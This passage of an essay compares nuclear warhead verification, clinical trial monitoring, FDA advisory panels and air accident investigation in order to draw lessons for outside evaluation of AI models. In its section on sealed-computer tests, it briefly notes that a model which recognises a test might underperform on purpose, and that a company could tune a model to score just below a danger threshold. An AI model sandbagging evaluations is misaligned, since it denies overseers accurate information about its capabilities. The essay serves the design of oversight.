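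Marshall's best defence is that people had asked to see a real test and he had shown them one. A dramatic test can inform the public honestly, and this one partly did. The flask could have leaked in front of the world's press, and the Board could not have hidden it. Anyone who had believed that a fast train would burst such a flask had good reason to change their mind. The aircraft crash was arguably even more honest, because its sponsors let the public watch a result that the sponsors did not want.

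But people can draw a false conclusion from accurate footage. Far more people saw the collision than read the test conditions, just as many news stories about AI models reach more people than the details of the staged scenarios behind them. The Board had hired the broadcaster Peter Fairley to give the commentary. At little cost, it could have put an engineer chosen by Greenpeace next to him to tell the same audience about the wheels, the rails and the nine-metre drop.

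## Checking a Soviet warhead without revealing its design, 1989

The guests at Old Dalby had to rely on the Board's instruments, but the American physicists who examined a Soviet nuclear warhead five years later brought their own detector. On 5 July 1989 they measured the radiation from a cruise missile aboard the cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the physicists did not represent their government.

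### A visit that both sides' experts opposed

In negotiations with the United States over START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships. The United States, which was ahead in these weapons, replied that nobody could verify such a limit. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) adds that the US Navy refused on principle to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, because many foreign ports objected to them.

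In December 1987 the two governments agreed to run joint experiments on the problem, but nothing happened. Thomas Cochran was a senior scientist at the NRDC, and Evgeny Velikhov was a physicist who advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In spring 1988 they decided to run an experiment themselves, according to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011).

Yuli Khariton, who directed the oldest Soviet weapons laboratory, protested that the measurement would let American laboratories work out the warhead's design. Gorbachev overruled him, according to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). The American government also opposed the visit. *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (Cochran, 1989) reports that the Navy feared the visit would set a precedent for allowing Soviet inspectors on its own ships.

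The five American physicists worked alongside more than two dozen Soviet scientists. The observers included the chief Soviet arms negotiator, a Soviet vice-admiral, three members of the US Congress, and reporters from the New York Times and the Washington Post. Cochran writes that the KGB, the Soviet security service, was "well represented". The hosts were so nervous that they rehearsed for weeks, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010).

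### What the detector recorded

Radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good detector can identify a material through a steel wall. The Soviet navy had emptied all but one of the Slava's 16 missile tubes. The Americans set a germanium detector on the loaded tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. They had learned the night before that they could measure for only ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. Cochran and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, added set-up and calibration periods before the official count and collected 24 minutes of data.

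The detector registered 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon, and calculated that the same equipment could probably have identified them from four metres away. A Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector detected the warhead from about 70 metres, while two other Soviet instruments missed it. A known weakness of all these methods was that enough shielding could hide a warhead.

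The 1989 check was a demonstration by Harry Collins's standard, since physicists already knew that warheads emit detectable radiation. Fetter says in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' podcast *The Reason We're All Still Here* that "it was really a demonstration" and that the open question was whether the Soviet government was sincere.

### What the measurement gave away

The team published the full spectrum, a chart of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. It revealed more than the warhead's presence. Traces of uranium-232 showed that Soviet factories had made the weapon's uranium from used reactor fuel. Low-energy gamma rays, which a thin layer of lead would have stopped, showed that almost no heavy metal lay between the uranium and the detector.

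Fetter and his colleagues also tried to work out the design by building simple models of a warhead and adjusting the layers until the predicted radiation matched the measurements. Many different combinations of layers fitted, and the mass of plutonium could vary by a factor of two. They concluded that a short measurement from a few positions could not reveal sensitive details.

Weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California then calculated the spectrum that each design they could think of would produce, and found one that matched the Slava's warhead fairly well. Cochran heard that they had identified its general type. He and the physicist Frank von Hippel, who was also aboard, doubt that this harmed Soviet security, but von Hippel concedes that Khariton "was right".

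How much a measurement reveals therefore depends on what the person reading it already knows. The physicists aboard had only the open literature, while Livermore had a library of secret designs. A host who considers only what the visitors could deduce will underestimate the risk, especially if the visitors publish their data.

### The political result

The visit got the publicity its organisers wanted. The two American newspapers ran stories every day of the trip, which also included visits to a plutonium factory and a laser test site. Cochran had invited reporters and politicians because he thought policy makers ignored even good reports but noticed a demonstration.

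The treaty, however, hardly changed. In September 1989 the two governments set ship-launched cruise missiles aside to negotiate the rest of the treaty. They eventually settled for a ceiling of 880 nuclear-armed missiles each and a yearly exchange of numbers. Cochran also suggested to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies store their tactical nuclear weapons ashore. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it.

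In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, and both sides did so without joint inspections. Von Hippel attributes the pledges to the fear of losing control of nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart. The Slava visit showed that a Soviet government would let foreigners measure a warhead, which many Americans had thought impossible, but there is little evidence that it changed American policy.

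### The information barrier

To avoid the risk that Khariton had worried about, Cochran proposed a detector in 1989 that would show only whether certain agreed gamma-ray energies were present. Specialists now call this kind of device an information barrier. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007, and it works in four steps.

1. The host and the inspector agree on a question, such as whether a sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium. The host must be willing to reveal the answer, and the inspector must find it useful.
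2. They turn the question into a number. The British-Norwegian device compares the amounts of two forms of plutonium and checks whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold, since the exact ratio may be secret.
3. The host's staff place a detector beside the container, and a closed electronic unit analyses the gamma rays.
4. The unit shows a green light for yes or a red light for no, and deletes the data.

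*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise in which the two countries tried an early version in June 2009. To avoid spreading weapons secrets, they swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a country that was dismantling a bomb called Odin, and British experts played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the notes afterwards.

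The light turned green all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the object declared to be the bomb had not been swapped at any point in the process. But they could not confirm that it was ever an Odin bomb. The two governments call this the "initialization problem". A green light means that an object passed the agreed test, but a host could build a different object that also passes.

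A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went worse. This time Norway sent the inspectors, and the organisers told the British hosts to put security first. According to the two countries' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors left unsure what the building was for and could not rule out that the hosts could fool the detector. An information barrier can protect a secret measurement, but inspectors still need to know a good deal about the building and equipment around it.

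The later report also distinguishes trust from confidence. Two countries may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would catch any cheating. In 2009 the hosts and inspectors became friendlier as the work went on. The governments welcomed this but warned that inspectors must stay professionally detached.

### Who handles the box last

Because the light conveys so little, the inspection depends on the box behind it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe two checks on the box in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The host must certify it, making sure that it cannot leak secret data, for instance through a hidden transmitter. The inspector must authenticate it, making sure that it works as designed and that the green light comes from a real measurement.

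These checks conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the box. Once the host has certified it, an inspector who opens it could plant something inside. But the host normally keeps the box between inspections, so the inspector needs to open it to look for tampering. After a measurement, the host has even more reason to refuse to let the inspector open it, because the box has held secret data.

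Britain and Norway tried to ease the conflict by designing the box together from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and could then take the original away to examine it. After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data. The two countries also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which was easier to check.

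In the 2009 exercise, however, the players only pretended to authenticate the equipment. Authentication caused friction when the United States and Britain ran their own exercise in 2010 and 2011, which Hauck and Russell (2016) describe in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*. The monitors had not expected to justify their checks to the host, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. They had reason to be reluctant, since telling the host exactly what they would check would also reveal what they would miss.

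### Proving a match without measuring the secret

A cleverer approach is to never record the secret at all. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014). They used an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

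They explain it with an example in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. Suppose each bag holds 30.

Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets in advance. In each pair, she puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. In the tenth pair, which he has not opened, each bucket holds 412 marbles. Alice pours one bag into each of these buckets. Bob then counts 442 marbles in both, so the bags must match, but he cannot tell that each bag held 30 because he does not know that each bucket started with 412.

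If Alice is cheating and one bag holds only 25 marbles, she can hide the difference by putting five extra in one bucket of a single pair. Her trick works only if Bob leaves that pair unopened, and the chance of that is one in ten. If they repeat the whole procedure, she has one chance in a hundred of getting away with it twice.

The inspector wants to know whether an item matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto an array of detectors. These would normally record a secret image, so the host preloads them with its negative. If a genuine warhead would add 1,800 counts at some point and the agreed total is 5,000, the host preloads 3,200. A genuine warhead then brings every point to about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture.

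The inspector decides at random which preloaded array to use on which object. A host with a fake would have to prepare one array to match it, and there would be an even chance that the inspector used that array on the genuine warhead instead. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. In the team's computer simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. The method also eases the conflict over the box, because after a successful test the detectors hold only a uniform count and the inspector can examine them freely.

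Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the method at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. They point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that it only shows that objects are alike. Without a reference that the inspector has good reason to accept, the objects could all be empty containers. A failed test can also leak information. If the neutron source never switched on, for example, the inspector would see the whole negative.

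### Which claims about AI can be a yes or a no

The Nature paper suggests that similar methods could compare other kinds of confidential data. An AI company has a secret model, and an outside evaluator often has secret test questions. In principle, both could go into a sealed computer that released only the answer the two sides had agreed to share. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) list several tools for giving evaluators deeper access, including secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer built for such uses. They would prefer evaluators to work on a company's premises but consider that unfeasible for now.

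The conflict between certification and authentication would arise again and be harder to resolve, because each side has something to hide. The company would have to make sure that the computer could not leak the model. The evaluator would have to make sure that the company had loaded the real model and could not read the test questions.

This method suits some safety claims well. One is that the company released the same model that the evaluators tested. A computer can reduce a model's files to a short string of characters, which will almost certainly differ if anyone has changed the files. Comparing the strings from the tested and released versions reveals nothing useful about the model. The check would also have to cover the filters and instructions that the company adds around the model. Another claim is that the company's log and its report show the same number of test runs. A sealed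 computer could also report whether a model's designs for dangerous DNA had passed an agreed test, without anyone needing to publish the designs.

A claim that a model scored below a danger threshold also has a yes-or-no answer, but that answer can be misleading. Glaser and his colleagues warn that a host who knows the threshold for a warhead test knows exactly which forms of cheating will go undetected. Similarly, a company could train a model until it scored just below the threshold. A model that recognised the test might also underperform without that training.

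Other claims need judgement that a sealed computer cannot supply, such as whether test scenarios resemble real use, or which expert is right when they disagree about how dangerous a model is. The initialization problem applies here too, because a green light would show that the score met the threshold but not that the score measured the danger. Inspectors might take a reference warhead from a deployed missile, but nobody has a model known to be safe to compare with a new one.

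Several answers that are harmless individually can also together reveal a secret, so Norway and Britain advise hosts to consider an inspector's requests as a whole. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so a company and an evaluator should agree on the full list of questions before the first test.

### What a lay witness could vouch for

Without knowing any physics, the members of Congress and reporters on the Slava could confirm that the Americans used their own detector and that the hosts opened the hatch at one point to show the tip of the missile. They could also have timed the measurement and found that it took 24 minutes instead of the planned ten. They had to rely on the physicists for the claim that the missile was nuclear, but the physicists published their spectrum, so other experts could check it.

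An information barrier destroys that record, leaving only the colour of a light and the accounts of the people who saw it, which makes an independent witness more valuable. Marleau and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography is meant to convince only the person taking part, whereas in arms control outsiders also want to know that the host and the inspector are not faking the result together. VERTIC, an independent organisation, observed the British-Norwegian project, but it specialised in verification and so was not a lay witness.

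In an AI test behind a barrier, a lay witness could confirm that the two sides wrote down the question and the threshold beforehand, and that the evaluator made any random choices in the open, such as by rolling dice. The witness could also check the tested model's fingerprint against the one the company published, and count the runs, including any that the company repeated after an unwelcome answer. None of this would reveal the model or the test questions. But a host that reads every notepad, as the Norwegian hosts did, could remove these facts, so the parties should agree in advance that the witness may publish them.

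The witness could not tell whether the box's result could be trusted or whether the box was answering a good question. To help readers judge the result, the witness would have to report who had authenticated the box, who had chosen that person, and what the host had refused to let them open. A lay witness at the 2009 exercise could truthfully have reported four green lights, but readers would also have needed to know that nobody had really authenticated the equipment.

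## Monitoring committees and lay members in clinical trials

The inspectors in the British-Norwegian exercises saw only a coloured light, because the data behind it were secret. In clinical trials, by contrast, a few outsiders see the most sensitive results, while the company paying for the trial does not. These outsiders form a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board. Most are experts who reach a finding, which makes them evaluators rather than witnesses, but some committees have included a patient. The boards that approve medical research in the United States must have lay members, and researchers have studied how those members fare.

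### Open and closed sessions

Researchers running a large trial typically assign patients at random to the new treatment or a placebo, and ideally neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. But someone has to check during the trial whether the treatment is harming people. In 1967 an advisory group recommended that the US National Heart Institute give this job to a formal committee of outside experts, because people who run a trial may not be objective about it.

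The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, describes the usual arrangement in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The sponsor, normally the company developing the treatment, appoints and pays the committee's members. Most are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. Members should have no other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. Before anyone looks at the results, the committee and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets out who may attend each meeting, what data the committee will see, and what evidence would justify stopping early.

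Many monitoring committee meetings begin with an open session, where the sponsor and the trial's doctors can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork. Then everyone leaves except the committee members and the statistician who prepared the figures. In this closed session, the committee compares outcomes across the treatment groups, including deaths, side effects and signs of benefit. Afterwards it recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, and reveals as little data as it can. Usually it tells the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed.

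The committee normally needs less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Either way, it only recommends, and the sponsor decides. The FDA can ask for the committee's records once the trial is over, but its guidance does not give members a way to object in public.

US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The FDA strongly recommends one for other trials in which patients could die or suffer serious harm. The FDA's 2024 guidance was still a draft in July 2026, so its 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, remained in force.

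### What happened when early results got out

Early results are unreliable because they rest on few cases, and repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual standard has a 5% chance of suggesting that it works or does harm. If statisticians run the same test at five evenly spaced points in the trial, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence at early checks.

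People who know the early results may also behave differently. A doctor who hears that the drug is doing well might recruit different patients or watch them less closely, and a sponsor might redesign the trial to suit the trend. Labeling the groups A and B does not solve the problem, and the FDA treats such data as if the groups were identified.

The LIGHT trial shows how much damage a leak can do. The American company Orexigen had to show that its weight-loss drug, Contrave, did not endanger the heart. It enrolled 8,910 overweight or obese patients, but a full answer would take years. The FDA agreed to consider approval once a quarter of the expected heart attacks, strokes and similar events had occurred, provided that the early results ruled out a doubling of the risk. They did, and the FDA approved Contrave in 2014. According to NEJM (2015), the idea of approving drugs on such early results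 came from the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who later led LIGHT, and Thomas Fleming, who later chaired its monitoring committee.

This shortcut meant that someone at the company had to see the early numbers. BioSpace's *Orexigen's Failure to Keep a Lid on it* reports that the committee gave them to a small Orexigen team under strict rules. The numbers looked very good, with 41% fewer events among patients on Contrave than among those on placebo (35 versus 59). The FDA said that Orexigen then shared the results widely within the company and with business partners, according to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*. Orexigen also used them in a patent application.

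In March 2015 the company disclosed the numbers to investors, and its shares rose 32% in a day. Nissen said releasing the numbers was "strictly forbidden", according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). An FDA official called the numbers "misleading" and "unreliable", BioWorld reports.

The official was right. Ten weeks later Nissen's steering committee, which ran the trial, published the results for the first half of the expected events. BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) gives the totals as 90 events on Contrave and 102 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Subtracting the early numbers leaves 55 events on Contrave and 43 on placebo in the second batch. The calculation is rough because reviewers may have reclassified some of the early events, but it suggests that the apparent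 protection had reversed.

The steering committee halted the trial, which had enrolled nearly 9,000 people, leaving its question unanswered. Nissen told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop it, but that the leak had left them no choice. Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, and Bruce Psaty wrote in an editorial, reproduced in The Hospitalist's *Research improprieties, misleading claims*, that Orexigen had ignored the monitoring committee and defied the FDA. According to AJMC, they warned that if companies kept breaching confidentiality, the FDA might have to demand complete safety studies before approving a drug.

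Secrecy in a trial is therefore more than a convenience for the sponsor, and in LIGHT the sponsor itself broke it. The secrecy is also temporary, because a trial's results can be released once the trial is over, whereas a warhead's design stays secret for decades.

### The AstraZeneca dispute of March 2021

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced the first results of a large American trial of the Covid-19 vaccine it had developed with the University of Oxford. Its press release, *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint* (2021), put the vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic illness at 79%, meaning that vaccinated people fell ill about a fifth as often as people who got the placebo.

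The monitoring board had seen more recent data. Late that night it told the company and two US government agencies that it was worried about the announcement. The agencies were the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and BARDA, which funds medicines and vaccines for emergencies. Shortly after midnight NIAID published a statement, which Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data* reproduces. NIAID said the board was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used "outdated information" and given "an incomplete view of the efficacy data". It urged the company to work with the board and publish current figures as quickly as possible.

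The New York Times soon obtained the board's letter to AstraZeneca. In it, the board put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74% and accused the company of misleading the public, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

AstraZeneca replied that the 79% came from an interim analysis, planned in advance, of cases up to 17 February. The figure was correct for those cases, but the board objected that the company had chosen to announce it a month later, when more complete evidence existed.

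On Thursday the company published the main analysis, which counted 190 cases, 49 more than the first analysis. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III primary analysis confirms safety and efficacy* (2021) gives an efficacy of 76% and reports that the company had presented the results to the board. Neither the company nor the University of Oxford (2021) called the new figure a correction, and both described it as consistent with the old one.

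The final figure was three points below the company's first number and two points above the top of the board's range. The margin of error ran from 68% to 82%, which covers every figure in the dispute. The company and the board differed only slightly on how well the vaccine worked. Their important disagreement was over whether a company may choose which of its results the public sees.

The board could object because it had seen the newer cases, and its objection could have an effect because it could tell someone other than the sponsor. WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) describes the board as an independent group within NIAID. Many boards report only to the company that appointed them. This one did not have to go to the press, because a public agency with its own reputation to protect could publish the concern within hours. An evaluator inside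 an AI company who has the right to go to its board of directors can also tell someone else, but the directors are part of the company.

NIAID did not reveal any trial data in its statement, and did not need to. An AI company could similarly show a small committee every test run, including the dangerous ones, and let the committee say publicly when a system card was out of date or incomplete, without describing any transcripts.

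The dispute's effect on public confidence is less clear. i-Base's *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine* argues that the board undermined confidence in the vaccine for no clear reason and should explain how it got its own estimate so wrong. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID, tried to limit the damage by saying the vaccine was likely very good. But i-Base offers an opinion rather than survey figures. Several European countries had also suspended the vaccine that month because of rare blood clots, so any fall in confidence would have had more than one cause.

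The benefit to accountability is clearer, since the public had fuller figures within three days. NIAID could probably have achieved this with less harm. It told people that something was wrong with the numbers but not how wrong, so they had to guess whether the vaccine was a little worse than advertised or useless. A sentence saying that the board expected a modest change would have helped.

### Seats for lay members

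American researchers who want to experiment on people usually need permission from an ethics board called an institutional review board. Federal regulations (45 CFR 46.107) require each board to have at least five members. At least one must be mainly concerned with nonscientific matters, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution, personally or through close family. The same person can meet both requirements. The board cannot approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present, which gives the lay member some power.

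An ethics board reviews a trial's plan, risks and consent form. It continues to oversee the trial but generally does not see results that compare the treatment groups. A lay member of the board can ask whether a volunteer would understand the consent form, but could not have noticed that AstraZeneca's figure was out of date.

The FDA's 2006 guidance suggests that some monitoring committees may benefit from a member, often a non-scientist, who brings the perspective of the people under study. This member would have the disease or be a close relative of someone who does, but would generally not be a participant in the trial, because knowing the early results might affect whether they kept taking the treatment. AIDS activists won a say in American HIV trials around 1990, and some monitoring committees for HIV trials have since included a member of the affected community.

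A patient on a monitoring committee has the fullest access any lay person gets in medical research. The patient sits in the closed session and sees what the experts see, but must keep the same secrets. The FDA has never required a seat for a patient, and the membership section of its 2024 draft guidance does not mention one, though it does suggest including a medical ethicist for especially risky trials. Some commenters on the draft raised patient representation, according to RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*. One difficulty is that the FDA wants members without strong views on the treatment, and a patient who volunteers may well have them.

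### Whether lay members make a difference

The evidence from ethics boards is mixed. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* summarises a study of 28 non-scientists on the 14 boards of the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency. The non-scientists said they contributed actively and the other members listened to them, and most saw the consent form as their main responsibility. But in studies at university hospitals, lay and outside members said they felt badly prepared and not respected. Members of all kinds were unsure what lay members were for.

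*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* also finds confusion about the role. Boards recruit lay members unsystematically, and some of the people they choose are retired doctors or scientists or have close ties to the university. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes with some pride how he represented the public on the board of Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, after more than 50 years as a research scientist and 25 years on ethics boards. He had also worked at Ochsner for a time after Hurricane Katrina. He was probably a very good reviewer, but filling the community seat this way adds another scientist to the board.

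Some evidence suggests that real outsiders see research risks differently. The scoping review cites a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than federal regulations do. The regulations may be too relaxed, or the public may overestimate the risks, but either way a board made up only of researchers would be less likely to discuss the discrepancy.

The number of lay members also seems to matter. *Enablers to successful patient and public involvement in Palliative Care Research* draws on interviews with members of the public who advise research teams. Those who served alone felt less able to influence decisions, and one said that being alone made people "more reluctant to say things". Members gained confidence from each other when there were two, and one coordinator recommended always having at least two. The study is about research teams rather than ethics boards,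 but the problem is probably similar on any committee with only one lay person among experts.

Most of this evidence comes from members' descriptions of their own experience, which do not show how often lay members speak or how often a board changes its decision because of them. How respected members feel may not reflect their influence, since someone who feels ignored may still have prompted a colleague to rewrite a consent form. To measure that influence, a witness would have to sit in on meetings and record who raised each objection and what became of it.

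### Drug advisory committees up to 2026

The FDA also asks outside experts for advice in public. At an advisory committee meeting, a drug's maker and FDA scientists present their evidence, the committee questions them, and patients and other members of the public can comment. The committee then usually votes. These committees include patient advocates and consumer representatives as well as doctors and statisticians. The FDA does not have to call a meeting or follow the vote.

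The FDA usually follows its expert panels' votes. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* cites a 2023 study in which the agency agreed with 97% of votes in favour and 67% of votes against. According to RAPS, Daval and colleagues, who have studied the panels' votes, take the consistent agreement as a sign that the panels play a key role in the FDA's decisions. But the FDA and a panel may also agree because they read the same data. The figures also describe whole panels, so they cannot show what the consumer member contributed.

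An open meeting may matter most when the FDA goes against the panel. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after its advisers had voted against it because they thought it did little for patients. The public knew about the disagreement and the reasons for it, and the approval became a major controversy.

The FDA was already using its advisory panels less before the Trump administration took office in 2025. AJMC reports that about half of new drugs went before a panel in 2010 and only 6% in 2021. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the total number of meetings, including those on vaccines and devices, then fell from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

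In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, said that he wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. He argued that they took a lot of work and were redundant now that the FDA was publishing its drug rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that meetings let outsiders comment before the FDA makes a decision, whereas letters explain it afterward. Lurie has the better argument, because a published letter contains only the FDA's account, which nobody outside the agency has had a chance to question.

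Lawrence describes a private press conference that the administration held in March 2026 in place of one such meeting. A senior FDA official, speaking anonymously, criticised UniQure's treatment for Huntington's disease and complained that advisory panels were slow and costly and that their members "do not do their homework". Reporters were present, as they had been at Bikini, but neither the company nor any patients were there to answer.

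The meetings resumed on 1 May 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace, and new FDA leaders then scheduled more for the summer. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* reports that in late July one panel voted 9 to 3 that Capricor had not shown that its cell therapy worked for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Days earlier, another panel had narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite thin evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) calls that vote a victory for health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the peptide meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

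The independence of a public meeting therefore depends on who is on the panel. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, which career staff used to do. Before the July meetings, the committee that reviewed Capricor's therapy had only four standing members, so the FDA had to add temporary ones.

On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new experts and consumer representatives. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who had called for more meetings, no longer had the job two months later. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that his replacement had held the post before. The FDA can decide drug by drug whether to hold a meeting, so its leaders will determine how often the new consumer representatives are heard.

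## Parties, observers and families in air accident investigations

The people who know most about a crashed airliner usually work for the companies that built and flew it. Investigators need their help, so a manufacturer often takes part in an inquiry that may blame it. Aviation has detailed rules about who may join such an inquiry and who may talk to the press, and these rules leave little room for independent witnesses. After an Air India crash in June 2025, several outsiders still asked to see the investigation more closely.

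### The party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, has about 400 employees. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. To manage this, it makes other organisations "parties" to an investigation, and they lend it specialists. The FAA, which regulates aviation, is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the other parties and admits only organisations that can contribute expertise. After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union.

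The federal regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a party's representative from holding a legal position or also representing claimants or insurers. Parties must follow the NTSB's instructions and can lose party status if they withhold information or disrupt the investigation.

Training slides from the National Weather Service (2019) describe how an investigation starts. A team leaves for the scene within hours. At the first meeting, with no lawyers or reporters present, the investigator in charge explains the rules, names the parties and any observers, and forms specialist groups. The groups report to each other at daily meetings, where they may share only facts. NTSB staff later analyse the evidence and write the report without the parties, though a party can submit its own view of the cause. The agency's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, then vote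 on the probable cause and on safety recommendations, according to guidance from the NTSB (2024).

Victims' families cannot be parties. Lawline's *Who Gets to Talk*, a course for lawyers, points out that families have perhaps the greatest interest in knowing what went wrong. The usual reason for excluding them is to keep the investigation separate from lawsuits. But this separation favors the airline and the manufacturer, which also expect to be in court and whose engineers learn the facts months before the families' lawyers do.

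The NTSB asked RAND, an American research organisation, to review the party system, and RAND published *Safety in the Skies* in 2000. RAND was worried about a conflict of interest, since the companies that help establish the facts are often defendants in the lawsuits that follow. It recommended strengthening the party system and drawing more on experts with no stake in the outcome, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

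The NTSB kept the party system, and the main argument for it is practical. An agency of 400 people cannot employ a specialist in every component of every aircraft, and a manufacturer that takes part can start fixing a dangerous fault as soon as it learns of one.

Parties with opposing interests can also check each other. After USAir flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing suggested that a startled pilot had pressed the left rudder pedal and held it down, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had probably jammed and moved in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. This kind of check works only if some party has a reason to raise an explanation the others would rather avoid, and no party represents the passengers.

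### Boeing talks to reporters

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing became a party to the investigation and signed the usual agreement. The NTSB (2024) restated the terms in a letter to the company that June. Until the agency adopts its final report, only its own staff may release information about the investigation, and only facts they have verified. Parties may not offer outsiders their opinions or analysis.

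On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice-president for quality, briefed reporters on improvements at the company's factories. She also explained that nobody had filled in the paperwork when workers opened the door plug, so nobody knew that its bolts needed putting back. Boeing had planned the briefing long in advance but had not told the NTSB.

Two days later the NTSB announced sanctions in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), which accused the company of "blatantly" violating the rules. Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information* reports that Boeing remained a party but lost access to the unpublished information the NTSB was producing. Boeing also lost the right to question witnesses at a public hearing in August. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) adds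 that the NTSB was coordinating with the Justice Department's fraud division, which was investigating whether Boeing had breached a 2021 settlement over two fatal crashes. In a further letter, the NTSB warned that Boeing could lose its party status if it broke the rules again. Boeing said it deeply regretted the comments and had intended them to make its own responsibility clear.

Much of what Lund told reporters agreed with what the NTSB eventually found. The agency complained that a company under investigation had chosen which facts the public heard first and had added its own explanation. AstraZeneca did something similar when it announced a correct but outdated figure for its vaccine. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual who did the work, when its purpose was to find the cause, not to assign blame.

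The sanction was probably easier to impose in June than it would have been in January, when investigators still needed Boeing's engineers every day. Even so, it shows that a public agency had the unusual power to limit what a company said about an inquiry into its own product. When outsiders test an AI model, the company usually sets the terms on which they may speak.

### Briefings, hearings and the docket

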